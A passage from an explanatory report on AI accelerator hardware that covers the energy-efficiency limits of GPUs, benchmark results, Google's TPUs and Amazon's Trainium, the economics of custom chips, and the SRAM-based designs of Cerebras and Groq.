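Nvidia can add a third and fourth die to a package, as in Rubin Ultra. Dally admits that with Blackwell "we kind of cheated a little bit", because doubling the silicon in a package also doubles the wafer area it uses. Larger packages need fewer links between chips, but they don't increase the computing power each wafer provides. They also draw more power. Efficiency rose only 1,250-fold while speed rose 5,000-fold, so the power draw of a single GPU roughly quadrupled.

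### Two estimates of the room left

In Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance*, Hobbhahn and Besiroglu (2022) fitted a model to 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021 and found that transistor size and the number of cores explained almost all the progress. They then extended both trends to their limits to estimate when GPUs would stop getting faster because transistors could shrink no further. Transistors stop shrinking at around 0.7 to 3 nanometres, and the number of cores stops growing when each core has as few transistors as a useful core can have. The median dates for these limits were 2030 and 2033. The model predicts that GPU speed will level off between 2027 and 2035, at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ 32-bit operations per second.

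Newer chips are a poor test of that speed limit because the model leaves out tensor cores, where Nvidia has put most of its effort. The H100's tensor cores already do about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second. The model's dates are also doubtful, because Hobbhahn and Besiroglu used the name of the manufacturing process as a stand-in for transistor size, and Dally's figures show that real dimensions have shrunk much less than the names. In an industry roadmap, the spacing of transistor gates falls only from 48 nanometres on the 3-nanometre process to 38 by 2037. That suggests slow progress for a long time rather than a sudden stop around 2030. The model also leaves out stacked chips, which could add transistors without shrinking them.

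Energy gives a better measure of the room left, because power limits both chips and data centres. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated how little energy a 4-bit operation could take on conventional digital transistors (CMOS is the technology behind nearly all of today's chips). They added the cost of switching transistors to the cost of charging the wires between them:

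energy per operation = (energy per switch × switches) + (capacitance per metre × wire length × wires × voltage²)

The estimate of energy per switch starts from the physical minimum for erasing a bit and adds a margin for reliability. A simple 4-bit multiplier has about 300 transistors, and perhaps a tenth of them switch at a time, which gives the lower end of the second row.

| Input | Range | Middle value |
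|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules | 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁹ |
| Switches, and wires, per operation | 30 to 3,000 | 300 |
| Capacitance per metre of wire | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ to 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ farads | 6.3 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Length of each wire | 12.5 to 190 nanometres | 49 |
| Supply voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 volts | 0.24 |

With the middle values, switching takes 5.2 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules and the wires take 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁷, so one joule is enough for about 9 × 10¹⁵ operations. Ho and colleagues repeatedly drew random values from the ranges and got a typical result of 4.7 × 10¹⁵. Their result is lower because the larger of the two energies dominates whenever they differ. They estimate that this is 207 times the efficiency of an H100, with a standard deviation of about a factor of 5, so anything from 40 to 1,000 times would be unsurprising.

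Blackwell allows a more direct comparison because it can do 4-bit arithmetic, which the H100 can't. A B200 does 9,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second at about 1,000 watts, or 9 × 10¹² per joule. The estimated limit is 520 times higher. This gap is wider than the H100's 207, even though the B200 is newer, because Ho and colleagues assumed that 4-bit operations would be 16 times as efficient as 16-bit ones, and on a real B200 they are only 4 times as efficient. If efficiency keeps improving by 40% per year, it will reach the limit almost 19 years after 2024, or about 14 years after if the true limit is one standard deviation lower. In either case, the physics of transistor arithmetic shouldn't stop progress before the late 2030s.

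However, the estimate leaves out memory, which is a serious omission for inference. By Ho and colleagues' figures, reading one bit from DRAM takes about 5 picojoules, so reading a 4-bit weight takes 20. A chip at the estimated limit could perform about 94,000 operations with that energy. It would have to use each weight for 47,000 tokens before arithmetic took as much energy as reading the weight, compared with roughly 90 tokens on a B200. Better transistors alone would therefore do very little to reduce the energy used in decode.

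A test chip from Nvidia's research group shows one way a designer could use some of the room for improvement. It reached 95.6 trillion 4-bit operations per second per watt while running a language model, about ten times the B200's rating, although half of its input values were zeros. The group achieved this by running the chip at 0.46 volts. At that voltage, it does only about 2 trillion operations per second per square millimetre, less than half the B200's rate. Matching a B200 would take about 2.6 times as much silicon, not counting memory controllers or links. Using more silicon to save power would be a bad trade when wafers are scarcer than power, as they were in parts of 2026.

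Dally expected a further 10-fold gain in efficiency from sparsity, number formats and less data movement. Improvement at 40% per year would use up that gain by 2031. If manufacturing also kept adding its 10% per year, the trend could last until about 2034. The 10-fold figure is one Nvidia executive's expectation, but it is well below what the physical limit allows.

### What independent tests measure

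A GPU's rated speed is a poor guide to how many users it can serve. InferenceX, an open benchmark run by SemiAnalysis, measures each system's total output per GPU at different speeds for the individual user. The chip companies lend SemiAnalysis the machines, and engineers at Nvidia and AMD help tune the software.

*InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, February 2026) reported that a GPU in a 72-GPU Blackwell rack produced up to 55 times as many tokens as an H100. The comparison used DeepSeek R1, a model made of many sub-networks called experts, only a few of which process any given token. Operators spread the experts over many GPUs so that each GPU holds a few and uses their weights for many users at once. The GPUs must then exchange data constantly. An NVLink group of 72 GPUs handles this much better than a group of 8, so the newer chips account for only part of the 55-fold gain.

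A comparison between two Blackwell systems supports this explanation. At 60 tokens per second per user, each GPU in the 72-GPU rack produced almost three times as many tokens as a B200 in an 8-GPU server. At 130 tokens per second per user, the rack had almost no advantage and cost more per token, because the smaller batches fit within 8 GPUs.

The factor of 55 applies at 75 tokens per second per user, where an H100 can serve few users at a time. A typical commercial provider of the same model served each user at about 35 tokens per second. The factor of 55 would therefore overstate a Blackwell rack's value to most customers.

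GPUs do much worse when one user wants answers very fast. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* (August 2026) calculate that an 8-GPU B200 server has 64 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth and that the model GLM-5 must read 42 gigabytes per token at 8 bits. That should allow about 1,500 tokens per second, but the best conventional software reached 136. GPUs normally run a model as thousands of small programs, one after another, and each start and stop takes time. The delay before memory responds also hasn't improved, although bandwidth has.

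Software called TileRT turns the whole model into one continuous program. It reached 494 tokens per second on that server, but could serve only one user at a time using eight GPUs. Jensen Huang has said that a 72-GPU rack can't deliver a thousand tokens per second, and Nvidia hopes to reach that speed with technology licensed from Groq.

InferenceX had no independent results for Rubin by August, though Nvidia had promised to submit some. The published tests also use fairly short prompts of 1,000 or 8,000 tokens. SemiAnalysis is moving to recorded coding sessions with a median input of 140,000 tokens, which will put more strain on memory.

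### Why buyers stay with Nvidia

AMD's MI355X is the clearest evidence that software, as well as hardware, keeps Nvidia ahead. With 8-bit numbers and the same open-source software, it roughly matched the B200 in the February tests. But the leading developers combine three techniques: using 4-bit numbers, separating prefill from decode, and spreading experts over many GPUs. On AMD's chips, each technique worked reasonably well by itself, but the combination performed badly. Patel and colleagues blame missing optimisation, because their calculations showed that the hardware should have done much better.

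Nvidia began building software for neural networks in 2010 and has added libraries for fields from medicine to self-driving cars. Its engineers keep improving a chip's performance after it goes on sale. Dally says six months of tuning made the H100 2.5 to 3 times as fast in an industry benchmark. Few engineers can do this work. AMD told SemiAnalysis it would start on the combined techniques after Chinese New Year, because most of its engineers with the right experience were in China.

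Even a rival with a better chip couldn't quickly replace Nvidia's output, because HBM is sold out and chip designs are settled well in advance. Buyers also value GPUs because an operator can move them from training to prefill or decode by changing the software, while a more specialised chip may sit idle when demand changes.

Today's AI models suit GPUs. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) describes cases in which a research idea wins because it fits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is the best idea. Researchers had most of the algorithms needed for neural networks by the end of the 1980s, but the networks lost out for decades because ordinary processors were bad at multiplying matrices. Then researchers tried GPUs, which companies had developed for video games. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats, and a year later another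 group did the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs.

The lottery may now work against newer ideas. Hooker gives the example of capsule networks, an image-recognition design meant to cope better with rotated objects. They ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on GPUs and TPUs, which are built around matrix multiplication. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) suggests that text diffusion models, an alternative to today's language models, could have the same problem. Neither example proves that a better idea lost, since nobody knows how well capsule networks would have worked on hardware made for them. When an audience member asked Dally whether academics could break the pattern, he responded by asking why we would want to.

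The hardware lottery favors AI models that suit existing chips. Those models rely on matrix multiplication, so the lottery benefits Google's TPUs as much as Nvidia's GPUs. Chips that compute in an unfamiliar way face a much higher barrier, because they need both customers and models that suit them.

### What weakens the software barrier

Adapting software to a new chip is mostly a fixed cost, so the largest buyers can afford it most easily. Suppose a company spends $10 billion a year on chips and pays 1,000 engineers $300,000 each to make its models run well on chips from an Nvidia rival. The engineers cost $300 million, so the company breaks even if the rival's chips are 3% cheaper for the same work. Because five companies own most of the world's AI chips, a few such decisions could shift much of the market away from Nvidia. Anthropic already runs its models on Amazon's Trainium2, and Z.ai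 says it trained a leading open model on Huawei's chips.

The software gap can also close quickly. AMD almost doubled its output on DeepSeek R1 at 4 bits in under two months, from December 2025 to January 2026. But Nvidia's software is improving too, and output per B200 doubled at some speeds between October and February.

AI-written code could eventually make the fixed cost low enough for everyone, but the evidence for this is thinner. SemiAnalysis found that coding agents speed up tuning once an engineer has worked out the general approach, but that new approaches still need expert judgment. Much work remains even on Nvidia's own chips. TileRT, for example, supports only a few models, and a change to a model's design can force its engineers to redo much of their work. A small company that wants to run many different models therefore still has good reason to buy Nvidia's GPUs, even at a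 higher price.

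## Google's TPUs and other chips that cloud companies design

At the end of 2025 Google held more AI computing capacity than any other company, and Epoch AI attributes this lead to Google's TPUs. Amazon has followed with Trainium, while OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta have smaller chip programmes. Designing their own chips lets these companies avoid most of Nvidia's markup, but the chips depend on the same factories and memory as GPUs.

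### The systolic array

A TPU does most of its calculations in a systolic array, a square grid of arithmetic units that pass numbers directly to their neighbours. Each unit holds one weight. It multiplies the number arriving from the left by that weight, adds the sum arriving from above, and sends the new sum down and the original number on to the right.

Suppose the table of weights has 1 and 2 in its top row and 3 and 4 in its bottom row, and the chip must process two tokens, (5, 6) and (7, 8). The first number of each token enters the top row, and the second enters the bottom row one step later.

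| Step | Weight 1 (top left) | Weight 2 (top right) | Weight 3 (bottom left) | Weight 4 (bottom right) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 × 1 = 5 | | | |
| 2 | 7 × 1 = 7 | 5 × 2 = 10 | 5 + 6 × 3 = 23 | |
| 3 | | 7 × 2 = 14 | 7 + 8 × 3 = 31 | 10 + 6 × 4 = 34 |
| 4 | | | | 14 + 8 × 4 = 46 |

The bottom row outputs 23 and 34 for the first token, and 31 and 46 for the second. The chip read each input number once and used it twice. Each partial sum went straight to the unit that used it next, so the chip never had to store it.

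The saving grows with the size of the grid. Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026) lists arrays of 256 by 256 units in Ironwood, the seventh-generation TPU. At each step, each array takes in 256 numbers and does 65,536 multiplications and as many additions.

Nvidia's tensor cores already give GPUs much of this benefit. Instruction overhead is down to about 11% of the energy they use, so a systolic array could save little more energy by reducing it further.

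However, the grid is somewhat less flexible. A table of 300 by 300 weights doesn't fit in one 256-by-256 array, so the chip processes it as four blocks, and only 34% of the units do useful work. The four-by-four pieces used in the first tensor cores would fit that table exactly. Developers can choose table sizes that suit the array, but some parts of a model still don't fill it. For example, Llama 3 70B does its attention calculations on lists of 128 numbers, which fill half the rows.

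The grid also takes time to fill and empty. In the example, each unit worked for two of the four steps. A 256-by-256 array would be busy 89% of the time when processing 4,096 tokens, but only 6% of the time with 32 tokens, unless the chip starts the next block before the previous one has left the grid. The grid is also poorly suited to looking up scattered entries in a large table, so Google adds separate units called SparseCores for that work.

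### Pods of thousands

Google connects Ironwood chips in a three-dimensional torus. Each chip has direct links to six neighbours, and the links at each edge of the grid wrap around to the opposite edge. A full pod has 9,216 chips and a total of 1.77 petabytes of HBM, and counts as about 21,500 H100e.

Much of the traffic in training suits this layout. When chips need to add up their partial results, they can form a ring. Each chip adds its own numbers to those it receives and passes the sum to the next chip, so each transfer crosses only one link. Google can therefore build very large groups without the switches that Nvidia uses.

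The torus is worse when any chip may have to send data to any other, as in models that spread their experts over many chips. If a pod's dimensions were 16 by 24 by 24, the farthest chip would be 8 + 12 + 12 = 32 links away. In Nvidia's 72-GPU rack, every GPU can reach every other through a switch.

Google now makes separate chips for training and inference. The training chip, TPU 8t, keeps the torus and extends it to 9,600 chips. The inference chip, TPU 8i, comes in groups of up to 1,152 and has a dedicated circuit for combining results during decode. Tom's Hardware reports that this circuit can cut the delay on each chip by up to a factor of five. Google claims that TPU 8i delivers 80% more performance per dollar than Ironwood for large mixture-of-experts models that have to answer quickly.

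### From an internal chip to a product

Google began using the first TPU in its data centres in 2015. It could only run inference, using 8-bit integers. Its single 256-by-256 array ran at 700 million cycles per second, giving it a peak of 92 trillion operations per second, a fiftieth of Ironwood's. The second generation, in 2017, could also train models, and Google began renting TPUs to cloud customers the next year.

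The table uses Epoch AI's median estimates of what Google pays Broadcom per chip.

| TPU | Preview | Main use | Price to Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| v5e | August 2023 | Inference | $2,700 |
| v5p | December 2023 | Training | $6,000 |
| v6e | October 2024 | Inference | $4,100 |
| v7 (Ironwood) | November 2025 | Both | $12,000 |
| 8t and 8i | 2026 | Training (8t), inference (8i) | |

Anthropic's orders made supplying TPUs to outside customers a large business. SemiAnalysis estimates that Anthropic committed in 2025 to over a million chips, buying more than 400,000 directly and renting 600,000 through Google's cloud. In April 2026 Anthropic added about 3.5 gigawatts of TPU capacity, starting in 2027, according to City AM's *Broadcom tightens grip on AI infrastructure with Anthropic, Google deal* (2026). The Daily Upside's *Broadcom Emerges as Anthropic IPO's Big Winner* reports that Anthropic's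 IPO filing shows $161 billion of five-year equipment leases with Broadcom. Anthropic must also pay Google at least $121.3 billion for cloud capacity, whether or not it uses that capacity, though *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) notes that the money is due only as Google delivers the capacity.

Google also sells TPUs for customers to install in their own buildings, though it keeps most of them. The Straits Times' *Google escalates Nvidia rivalry with specialised versions of AI chips* (2026) names Apple, Meta, Oracle and the trading firm Jump Trading among its clients. Two reconfigured versions of the existing chips will follow in 2027, one for confidential work and one for very long inputs.

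### How many TPUs there are

Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, about 65% more than in the second, according to *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* (You, 2026). Their total computing capacity doubled to 2 million H100e, because the average capacity per chip also rose, from about 2.1 H100e to 2.5. Part of that rise probably comes from TPU 8i, which Broadcom began shipping in the same quarter.

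TPUs made up about 22% of new capacity at the end of 2025 and, if the industry has stayed on trend, about the same share in the third quarter of 2026, so one doubling in a quarter doesn't mean that they are overtaking GPUs. Google's chips accounted for about 1 million H100e in the last quarter of 2025, and Broadcom's best quarter came to about twice that. Doubling in three quarters is equivalent to growing 2.5-fold per year, which is the trend for the whole industry. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship 23 million H100e in 2026, or nearly 6 million in an average quarter, about three times Broadcom's best.

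Broadcom's forecast also implies a fairly steady share. It expects $58 billion of AI chip revenue in 2026, and its chief executive, Hock Tan, has told investors to expect that figure to roughly double in each of the next two years. If chips also do 30% more work per dollar each year, the computing capacity Broadcom supplies would grow about 2.6-fold per year.

DIGITIMES estimates that Broadcom and MediaTek, a Taiwanese chip designer that also works on TPUs, will together need 393,000 CoWoS wafers in 2027, UDN reports. That is 18% of the demand from all TSMC's CoWoS customers, and slightly less than the 400,000 wafers that Nvidia will add to its existing use. Some of Broadcom's wafers will go to chips for OpenAI and Meta.

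The supply-chain analyst Ming-Chi Kuo is more optimistic about TPUs. He expects shipments of 8 to 9 million in 2027, 14 to 15 million in 2028 and 16 to 18 million in 2029, according to Asianet Newsable's *More Pain For NVDA?*. He has also reported that Google cut its planned 2027 deliveries of TPU 8i by about a million, according to Trading Center's *Google, Kuo segnala un taglio del 20% ai TPU Broadcom* (2026), although more TPU 8t chips may replace some of them. Even 7 to 8 million TPUs would require 18 to 20 working chips per wafer from the 393,000 wafers DIGITIMES estimates. A wafer holds about 18 packages the size of Blackwell, including any that fail, so at least one of the two estimates is probably wrong unless TPU packages are much smaller.

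Kuo says OpenAI will seek about 12 million TPUs over 2028 and 2029, and Anthropic about 14 million. Together they would take 26 million of the 30 to 33 million he expects Google to ship in those two years, leaving at most 7 million for Google and everyone else. Google is unlikely to accept that, so OpenAI and Anthropic will probably get fewer chips than they want.

### Trainium and the smaller programmes

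Amazon's subsidiary Annapurna Labs designs Trainium chips with help from the chip companies Marvell and Alchip. These chips also contain systolic arrays, but with 128 by 128 units. The smaller grid reuses each number less often, but it leaves a smaller share of units idle when a table of weights doesn't divide evenly into grid-sized pieces. On the table of 300 by 300 weights, 61% of the units would do useful work.

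Trainium2, introduced in late 2024, was Amazon's first AI chip to reach large scale. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon received about 300,000 in 2024, 450,000 in the first half of 2025 and 650,000 in the second half. Together, these 1.4 million chips provide about 0.9 million H100e, less than half the compute of the TPUs Broadcom shipped in a single quarter of 2026. Anthropic has been the main user and has committed at least $110 billion to Amazon for future capacity.

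Trainium3 became generally available in December 2025. The best public guide to its early volume is a forecast from February 2025, in which Morgan Stanley expected TSMC to make about 180,000 that year. Amazon is preparing for more, since Chen reports that Annapurna has obtained more 3-nanometre capacity at TSMC. Google Cloud's chief executive, Thomas Kurian, said in September 2026 that Google's TPU business was twice the size of its nearest cloud rival's, presumably Amazon's (ServerNews' *Google опережает ближайшего конкурента по продажам ИИ-ускорителей вдвое* (2026)).

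OpenAI designed its first chip, Jalapeno, with Broadcom, which began shipping it in the third quarter of its 2026 fiscal year. Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4* reports that Meta's chips are ramping up too. Meta and Microsoft have had chip programmes for years, but Epoch AI says they produce far fewer chips than Google and Amazon. Meta also buys TPUs, and OpenAI reportedly wants millions of them, so a company can't secure a large supply just by designing its own chip.

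### When a company should design its own chip

Neil Thompson and Svenja Spanuth argued in *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* (2021) that computing is splitting into two lanes. *Transformative AI and Compute* summarises the argument. Uses with enough demand and a sufficiently specific workload get specialised processors and move into a fast lane, while everything else stays in a slow lane on general-purpose processors. The reason is that designing a chip costs about the same whether the company makes a thousand or a million:

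chips needed to break even = design cost ÷ saving per chip

The saving comes from the price of the GPUs that the chip replaces. The B200 column below uses Nvidia's rack version and the middle of Epoch AI's price range.

| | TPU v7 | Trainium2 | B200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price to the owner | $12,000 | $4,000 | $37,000 |
| Computing speed (H100e) | 2.3 | 0.66 | 2.5 |
| Price per H100e | $5,200 | $6,100 | $14,800 |
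| Memory | 192 GB | 96 GB | 192 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 7.4 TB/s | 2.9 TB/s | 8 TB/s |

The prices are not fully comparable, because Nvidia's includes some server parts and the TPU's leaves out networking. A TPU's rated computing speed is 93% of a B200's. Google would pay Nvidia about $34,400 for that much speed, so each TPU saves it $22,400. At that rate, Google would recover an assumed $1 billion cost of designing a TPU and writing its software after about 45,000 chips, which is how many Broadcom shipped every five days in the third quarter of 2026.

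The next table changes the assumptions.

| Change | Saving per TPU | Chips needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| None | $22,400 | 45,000 |
| GPUs do 30% more work per dollar by the time the TPU is ready | $14,500 | 69,000 |
| The TPU does 30% less useful work than its rating implies | $12,100 | 83,000 |
| Nvidia halves its price | $5,200 | 192,000 |
| All three | Loss of $2,700 | Never |

Google buys enough chips to absorb any one of these setbacks, and probably a design cost several times higher. A company that needs 10,000 chips would save only $224 million even in the first row, so it should buy GPUs or someone else's TPUs.

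The case for custom chips is weakest where it assumes that Nvidia's prices will stay high. A B200 costs about $6,400 to make, so Nvidia could halve the chip's price and still keep most of the revenue as gross profit. It has little reason to do so while it can sell everything it makes, but large buyers can already use TPUs to bargain. SemiAnalysis' *TPUv7* (2025) argues that a customer can gain from adopting TPUs before turning one on, presumably because Nvidia has to offer better terms.

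Outside customers may save much less from using TPUs than Google does. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that Broadcom arranged $35 billion of financing for a one-gigawatt deployment for Anthropic. Epoch AI puts the typical cost of servers and networks at $26 billion per gigawatt of IT power. The two figures may cover different equipment, but they provide no evidence that Anthropic gets its TPUs at a third of Nvidia's price.

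Specialised chips are also harder to reuse. An analyst at the ratings agency KBRA warned that if Anthropic stopped paying, its TPUs would be harder to re-lease than Nvidia's GPUs because fewer companies can use them (UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments* (2026)). Google is developing software called TorchTPU to attract more outside users, which would reduce both that risk and Nvidia's software advantage.

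### How different a TPU is from a GPU

Google's chip chief, Amin Vahdat, says the future is "going to be about specialisation". Google's TPUs differ from Nvidia's GPUs in using large systolic arrays, connecting thousands of chips in a torus, and having separate versions for training and inference. If Google can keep dividing the work among more specialised chips, its efficiency lead over GPUs may grow.

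Present chips provide little support for that view. An Ironwood has to do about 630 operations per byte read from memory to keep its arithmetic units busy, and a B200 about 620. By the speed rule from the first section, memory limits both chips in almost the same situations. With a 70-gigabyte model, a single Ironwood could generate at most 105 tokens per second for one user, and a B200 at most 114. TPU 8t adds 4-bit arithmetic, which Blackwell already had.

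Users treat the chips as close substitutes too. Anthropic runs its models on Trainium, TPUs, and Nvidia and AMD GPUs, and manages them as a single shared resource, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). A new computing paradigm would probably require different models, or at least very different algorithms. TPUs run the same models and algorithms as GPUs, and have brought a far smaller gain than specialised chips brought to Bitcoin mining.

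An Ironwood costs about $5,000 to manufacture, or $2,200 per H100e, compared with about $2,600 per H100e for a B200. That $400 accounts for only about 4% of the $9,600 difference in the two chips' prices per H100e. Nearly all the rest comes from Nvidia's profit margin being higher than Broadcom's.

TPUs can therefore increase the world's supply of compute when money is the limit, but hardly at all when memory is. An Ironwood uses 83 gigabytes of HBM per H100e and a B200 uses 77, so giving Google memory that would have gone to Nvidia's B200s adds no computing speed. A site with a gigawatt of IT power costs about $38 billion, of which Nvidia's chips account for about $19 billion. If a company could fill the same site with equally efficient chips at TPU prices per H100e, the total would fall to about $25 billion, and the same budget would build about 50% more sites. A company could save that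 much only if it paid what Google pays for chips and HBM were no longer scarce.

Forecasts that count chips don't measure how much computing capacity each kind will provide. Analysts at Omdia expect custom chips to outsell GPUs by number as soon as 2028. But if the two sold equally well that year, and the average custom chip provided 2.5 H100e while the average GPU provided 5, GPUs would still provide two thirds of the new capacity.

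TPU 8i may be the start of a larger difference. Google's *Our eighth generation TPUs* lists 384 megabytes of SRAM for the chip, three times as much as the previous generation, so that it can keep the data it is actively using close to the arithmetic units. One chip could hold only about half a percent of a 70-gigabyte model in SRAM, but 1,152 chips together have about 440 gigabytes. Each chip still has 288 gigabytes of HBM, so the design remains subject to the memory shortage.

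## Cerebras and Groq: chips that keep the model in on-chip memory

Unlike TPU 8i, the chips designed by the American companies Cerebras and Groq have no HBM and hold a model's weights in SRAM. They generate text for a single user much faster than a GPU, but they have so little memory that a large model needs dozens of Cerebras's wafer-sized chips or thousands of Groq's small ones.

### Why SRAM is fast and small

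A GPU's speed for one user depends on how fast it can read the weights from HBM, and all of that data passes through a limited number of connections along the chip's edge. SRAM is spread among the arithmetic units in thousands of small blocks, which can send data to the nearest units at the same time.

An SRAM cell uses six transistors to store one bit, while a DRAM cell uses one transistor and a capacitor. According to Cerebras, its current chip, the WSE-3, has 4 trillion transistors and 44 gigabytes of SRAM. At six transistors per bit, the memory takes 2.1 trillion transistors, about half the total.

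Cerebras's WSE-3 takes up nearly a whole wafer and has about 29 times as much silicon as a B200. *Cerebras — Faster Tokens Please* (Xie, Nanos and Kan, 2026) explains that Cerebras leaves 84 identical dies in one piece and runs wires across the strips where a saw would normally cut them apart.

Every wafer has defects, so a chip this large can't depend on all its parts working. Cerebras divides it into 970,000 tiny cores, uses 900,000 of them, and changes the upper wiring layers for each batch of wafers to bypass defective cores. Nearly every wafer ends up in a working machine. But tiny cores do less arithmetic per square millimetre than a GPU's large matrix units. Cerebras advertises 125,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which assumes the chip can skip seven of every eight operations. Without skipping, it does about 15,600 trillion per second, or 7.9 H100e.

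Groq's chip, the LPU, is small. NVIDIA, which now sells it, lists 500 megabytes of SRAM and 150 terabytes per second of bandwidth per chip, with 256 chips in a rack. Many LPUs work together on each layer of a model and must combine their results before the next layer can start. With only a few users, each transfer is so short that arranging it can take longer than sending the data. Groq's compiler therefore plans every calculation and transfer in advance, down to the clock cycle. Each chip sends a piece of its result as soon as it is ready, and the receiving chip's instructions are already timed to its arrival.

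### A 70-billion-parameter model on three chips

At 8 bits per weight, a model with 70 billion parameters takes up 70 gigabytes. The table shows how many chips it takes to hold the weights, and how fast those chips could generate text for one user if reading the weights were the only limit. The last row gives the number of chips needed for a model with 1.6 trillion parameters.

| | Nvidia B200 | Cerebras WSE-3 | Groq 3 LPU |
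|---|---|---|---|
| Memory per chip | 192 GB | 44 GB | 0.5 GB |
| Memory bandwidth per chip | 8 TB/s | 21,000 TB/s | 150 TB/s |
| Chips to hold 70 billion weights | 1 | 2 | 140 |
| Bandwidth ceiling for one user, tokens per second | 114 | 300,000 | 300,000 |
| Chips to hold 1.6 trillion weights | 9 | 37 | 3,200 |

Cerebras and Groq have the same ceiling by coincidence. The 140 LPUs read their shares of the weights simultaneously, with a combined bandwidth of 21,000 terabytes per second. The two Cerebras wafers hold different layers and process each token one after the other, so each token gets the bandwidth of only one wafer at a time.

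Neither system comes close to 300,000 tokens per second. On the WSE-3, the arithmetic for one token takes 9 microseconds, longer than the 3.3 microseconds for reading the weights. Sending data between wafers adds about 5 microseconds each way. These delays lower the maximum speed to roughly 50,000 tokens per second, and actual speeds are far lower. Xie and colleagues report up to 2,000 tokens per second for GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, a 120-billion-parameter OpenAI model that runs on Cerebras.

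NVIDIA reports that Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, measured 3,431 tokens per second on Groq's chips (LPUs) running Gemma 4 31B, a 31-billion-parameter model, after a prompt of 100,000 tokens. NVIDIA set up the test system in its own data centre. A full rack of LPUs has enough bandwidth for about 600,000 tokens per second on this model, even with 16-bit weights, so the test reached about half a percent of that limit. At the measured speed, each token takes 0.29 milliseconds. In a model with 60 layers, that leaves about 5 microseconds per layer for reading, arithmetic and combining the results, so small delays take up nearly all the time.

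SRAM's practical advantage is therefore much smaller than the ratio of bandwidths suggests, though still large. Eight B200s running the TileRT software generated 494 tokens per second on a model that needs to read a similar amount of data per token. Groq's result is seven times as fast. *Cerebras's Next Generation CS-4* (Xie, Shan and Chu, 2026) estimates that Blackwell with ordinary GPU software can realistically generate about 100 tokens per second when it serves a reasonable number of users.

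### Large models and many users

DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters. Xie, Shan and Chu calculate that it needs about 20 Cerebras systems, or about 40 to serve 256 requests at once, which would cost over $20 million and use a megawatt of power. Their lower figure is consistent with 4-bit weights, which would take up 19 wafers.

Work is also hard to split across wafers, because each WSE-3 can exchange only 150 gigabytes per second with the outside, a sixth of what a single Blackwell GPU can send over NVLink. All 84 dies on a wafer have to be identical for the wiring between them to line up, so adding link circuits at the edge would mean putting them in every die, including those in the middle, where they would be useless. To work within this limited bandwidth, Cerebras gives each wafer a few layers of the model and sends only small intermediate results from one wafer to the next. With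 20 wafers and 5 microseconds per transfer, a token spends 100 microseconds in transit, which would limit the speed to 10,000 tokens per second even if calculation took no time.

Estimates of the real speed on large models have changed quickly. In May 2026, Xie and colleagues expected fewer than 1,000 tokens per second for models with over a trillion parameters and very long contexts. In August, they estimated 2,000 tokens per second for the current system on the leading models and nearly 4,000 for its successor, the CS-4. The CS-4 runs the same wafer at twice the clock speed and nearly twice the power, so it has twice the bandwidth but the same 44 gigabytes of memory.

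With many users, memory capacity matters more than bandwidth, because each conversation needs its own key-value cache. The next table compares two wafers with 32 B200s, using the May article's rough estimate that one wafer is equivalent to $1 million of Nvidia hardware, or 16 GPUs. The model is Llama 3 70B at 8 bits, with 1.3 gigabytes of cache per conversation. The wafer speed is assumed, and the GPU speed is the maximum their memory bandwidth allows.

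| | Two WSE-3 wafers | 32 B200s |
|---|---|---|
| Memory left after storing the weights | 18 GB | 122 GB per GPU |
| Conversations at once | 13 | 2,976 |
| Tokens per second for each user | 2,000 | 42 |
| Tokens per second in total | 26,000 | 125,000 |

Even at half their maximum throughput, the GPUs would produce more than twice as many tokens in total as the wafers. The wafers would serve each user almost 50 times as fast, but with fewer tokens to sell, their operator would have to charge much more per token.

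Long conversations make the comparison worse for SRAM. Xie, Nanos and Kan collected about 432,000 requests from coding agents and found a median length of 96,300 tokens. At that length, Llama 3 70B needs about 31 gigabytes of cache per conversation, so a B200 could hold three conversations, while the two wafers couldn't hold any. Newer models such as DeepSeek V4 compress their caches heavily, so Xie, Nanos and Kan think Cerebras might become attractive even for models with over a trillion parameters.

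### What speed costs, and who pays for it

GPUs also become expensive when they generate text quickly for each user. In one configuration that SemiAnalysis tested, raising the speed for each user from 25 to 260 tokens per second cut each GPU's output from about 5,900 tokens per second to 200, so each token cost about 30 times as much to produce. SRAM chips should therefore be compared with GPUs running at similar speeds, rather than with GPUs serving as many users as possible.

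Some customers do pay for speed. Anthropic charged six times the normal price for a fast mode of Claude Opus 4.6 that was meant to be 2.5 times as fast. SemiAnalysis spent 80% of its AI budget on this mode in April 2026, and many of its engineers refused to move to the newer Opus 4.7 because it had no fast mode. Measurements through OpenRouter, a model marketplace, showed that the fast mode had slowed to about 70 tokens per second, compared with 40 for the standard version. One research firm's habits are weak evidence about the whole market, but they show that buyers may prefer an older model if it is fast enough.

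### Dividing the work between GPUs and SRAM chips

Operators can avoid some of SRAM's weaknesses by giving GPUs the work that needs a lot of memory. NVIDIA describes three ways to combine a rack of Rubin GPUs with racks of LPUs.

1. The GPUs process the prompt and send the resulting cache to the LPUs, which generate the whole answer.
2. The GPUs keep the cache and do the attention calculations, in which the model consults the earlier tokens. The LPUs hold most of the weights and do the rest of each layer. The two exchange small results repeatedly for every token.
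3. The LPUs run a small model that guesses the next few tokens, and a large model on the GPUs checks the guesses together. The GPUs read their weights once per group of guesses instead of once per token.

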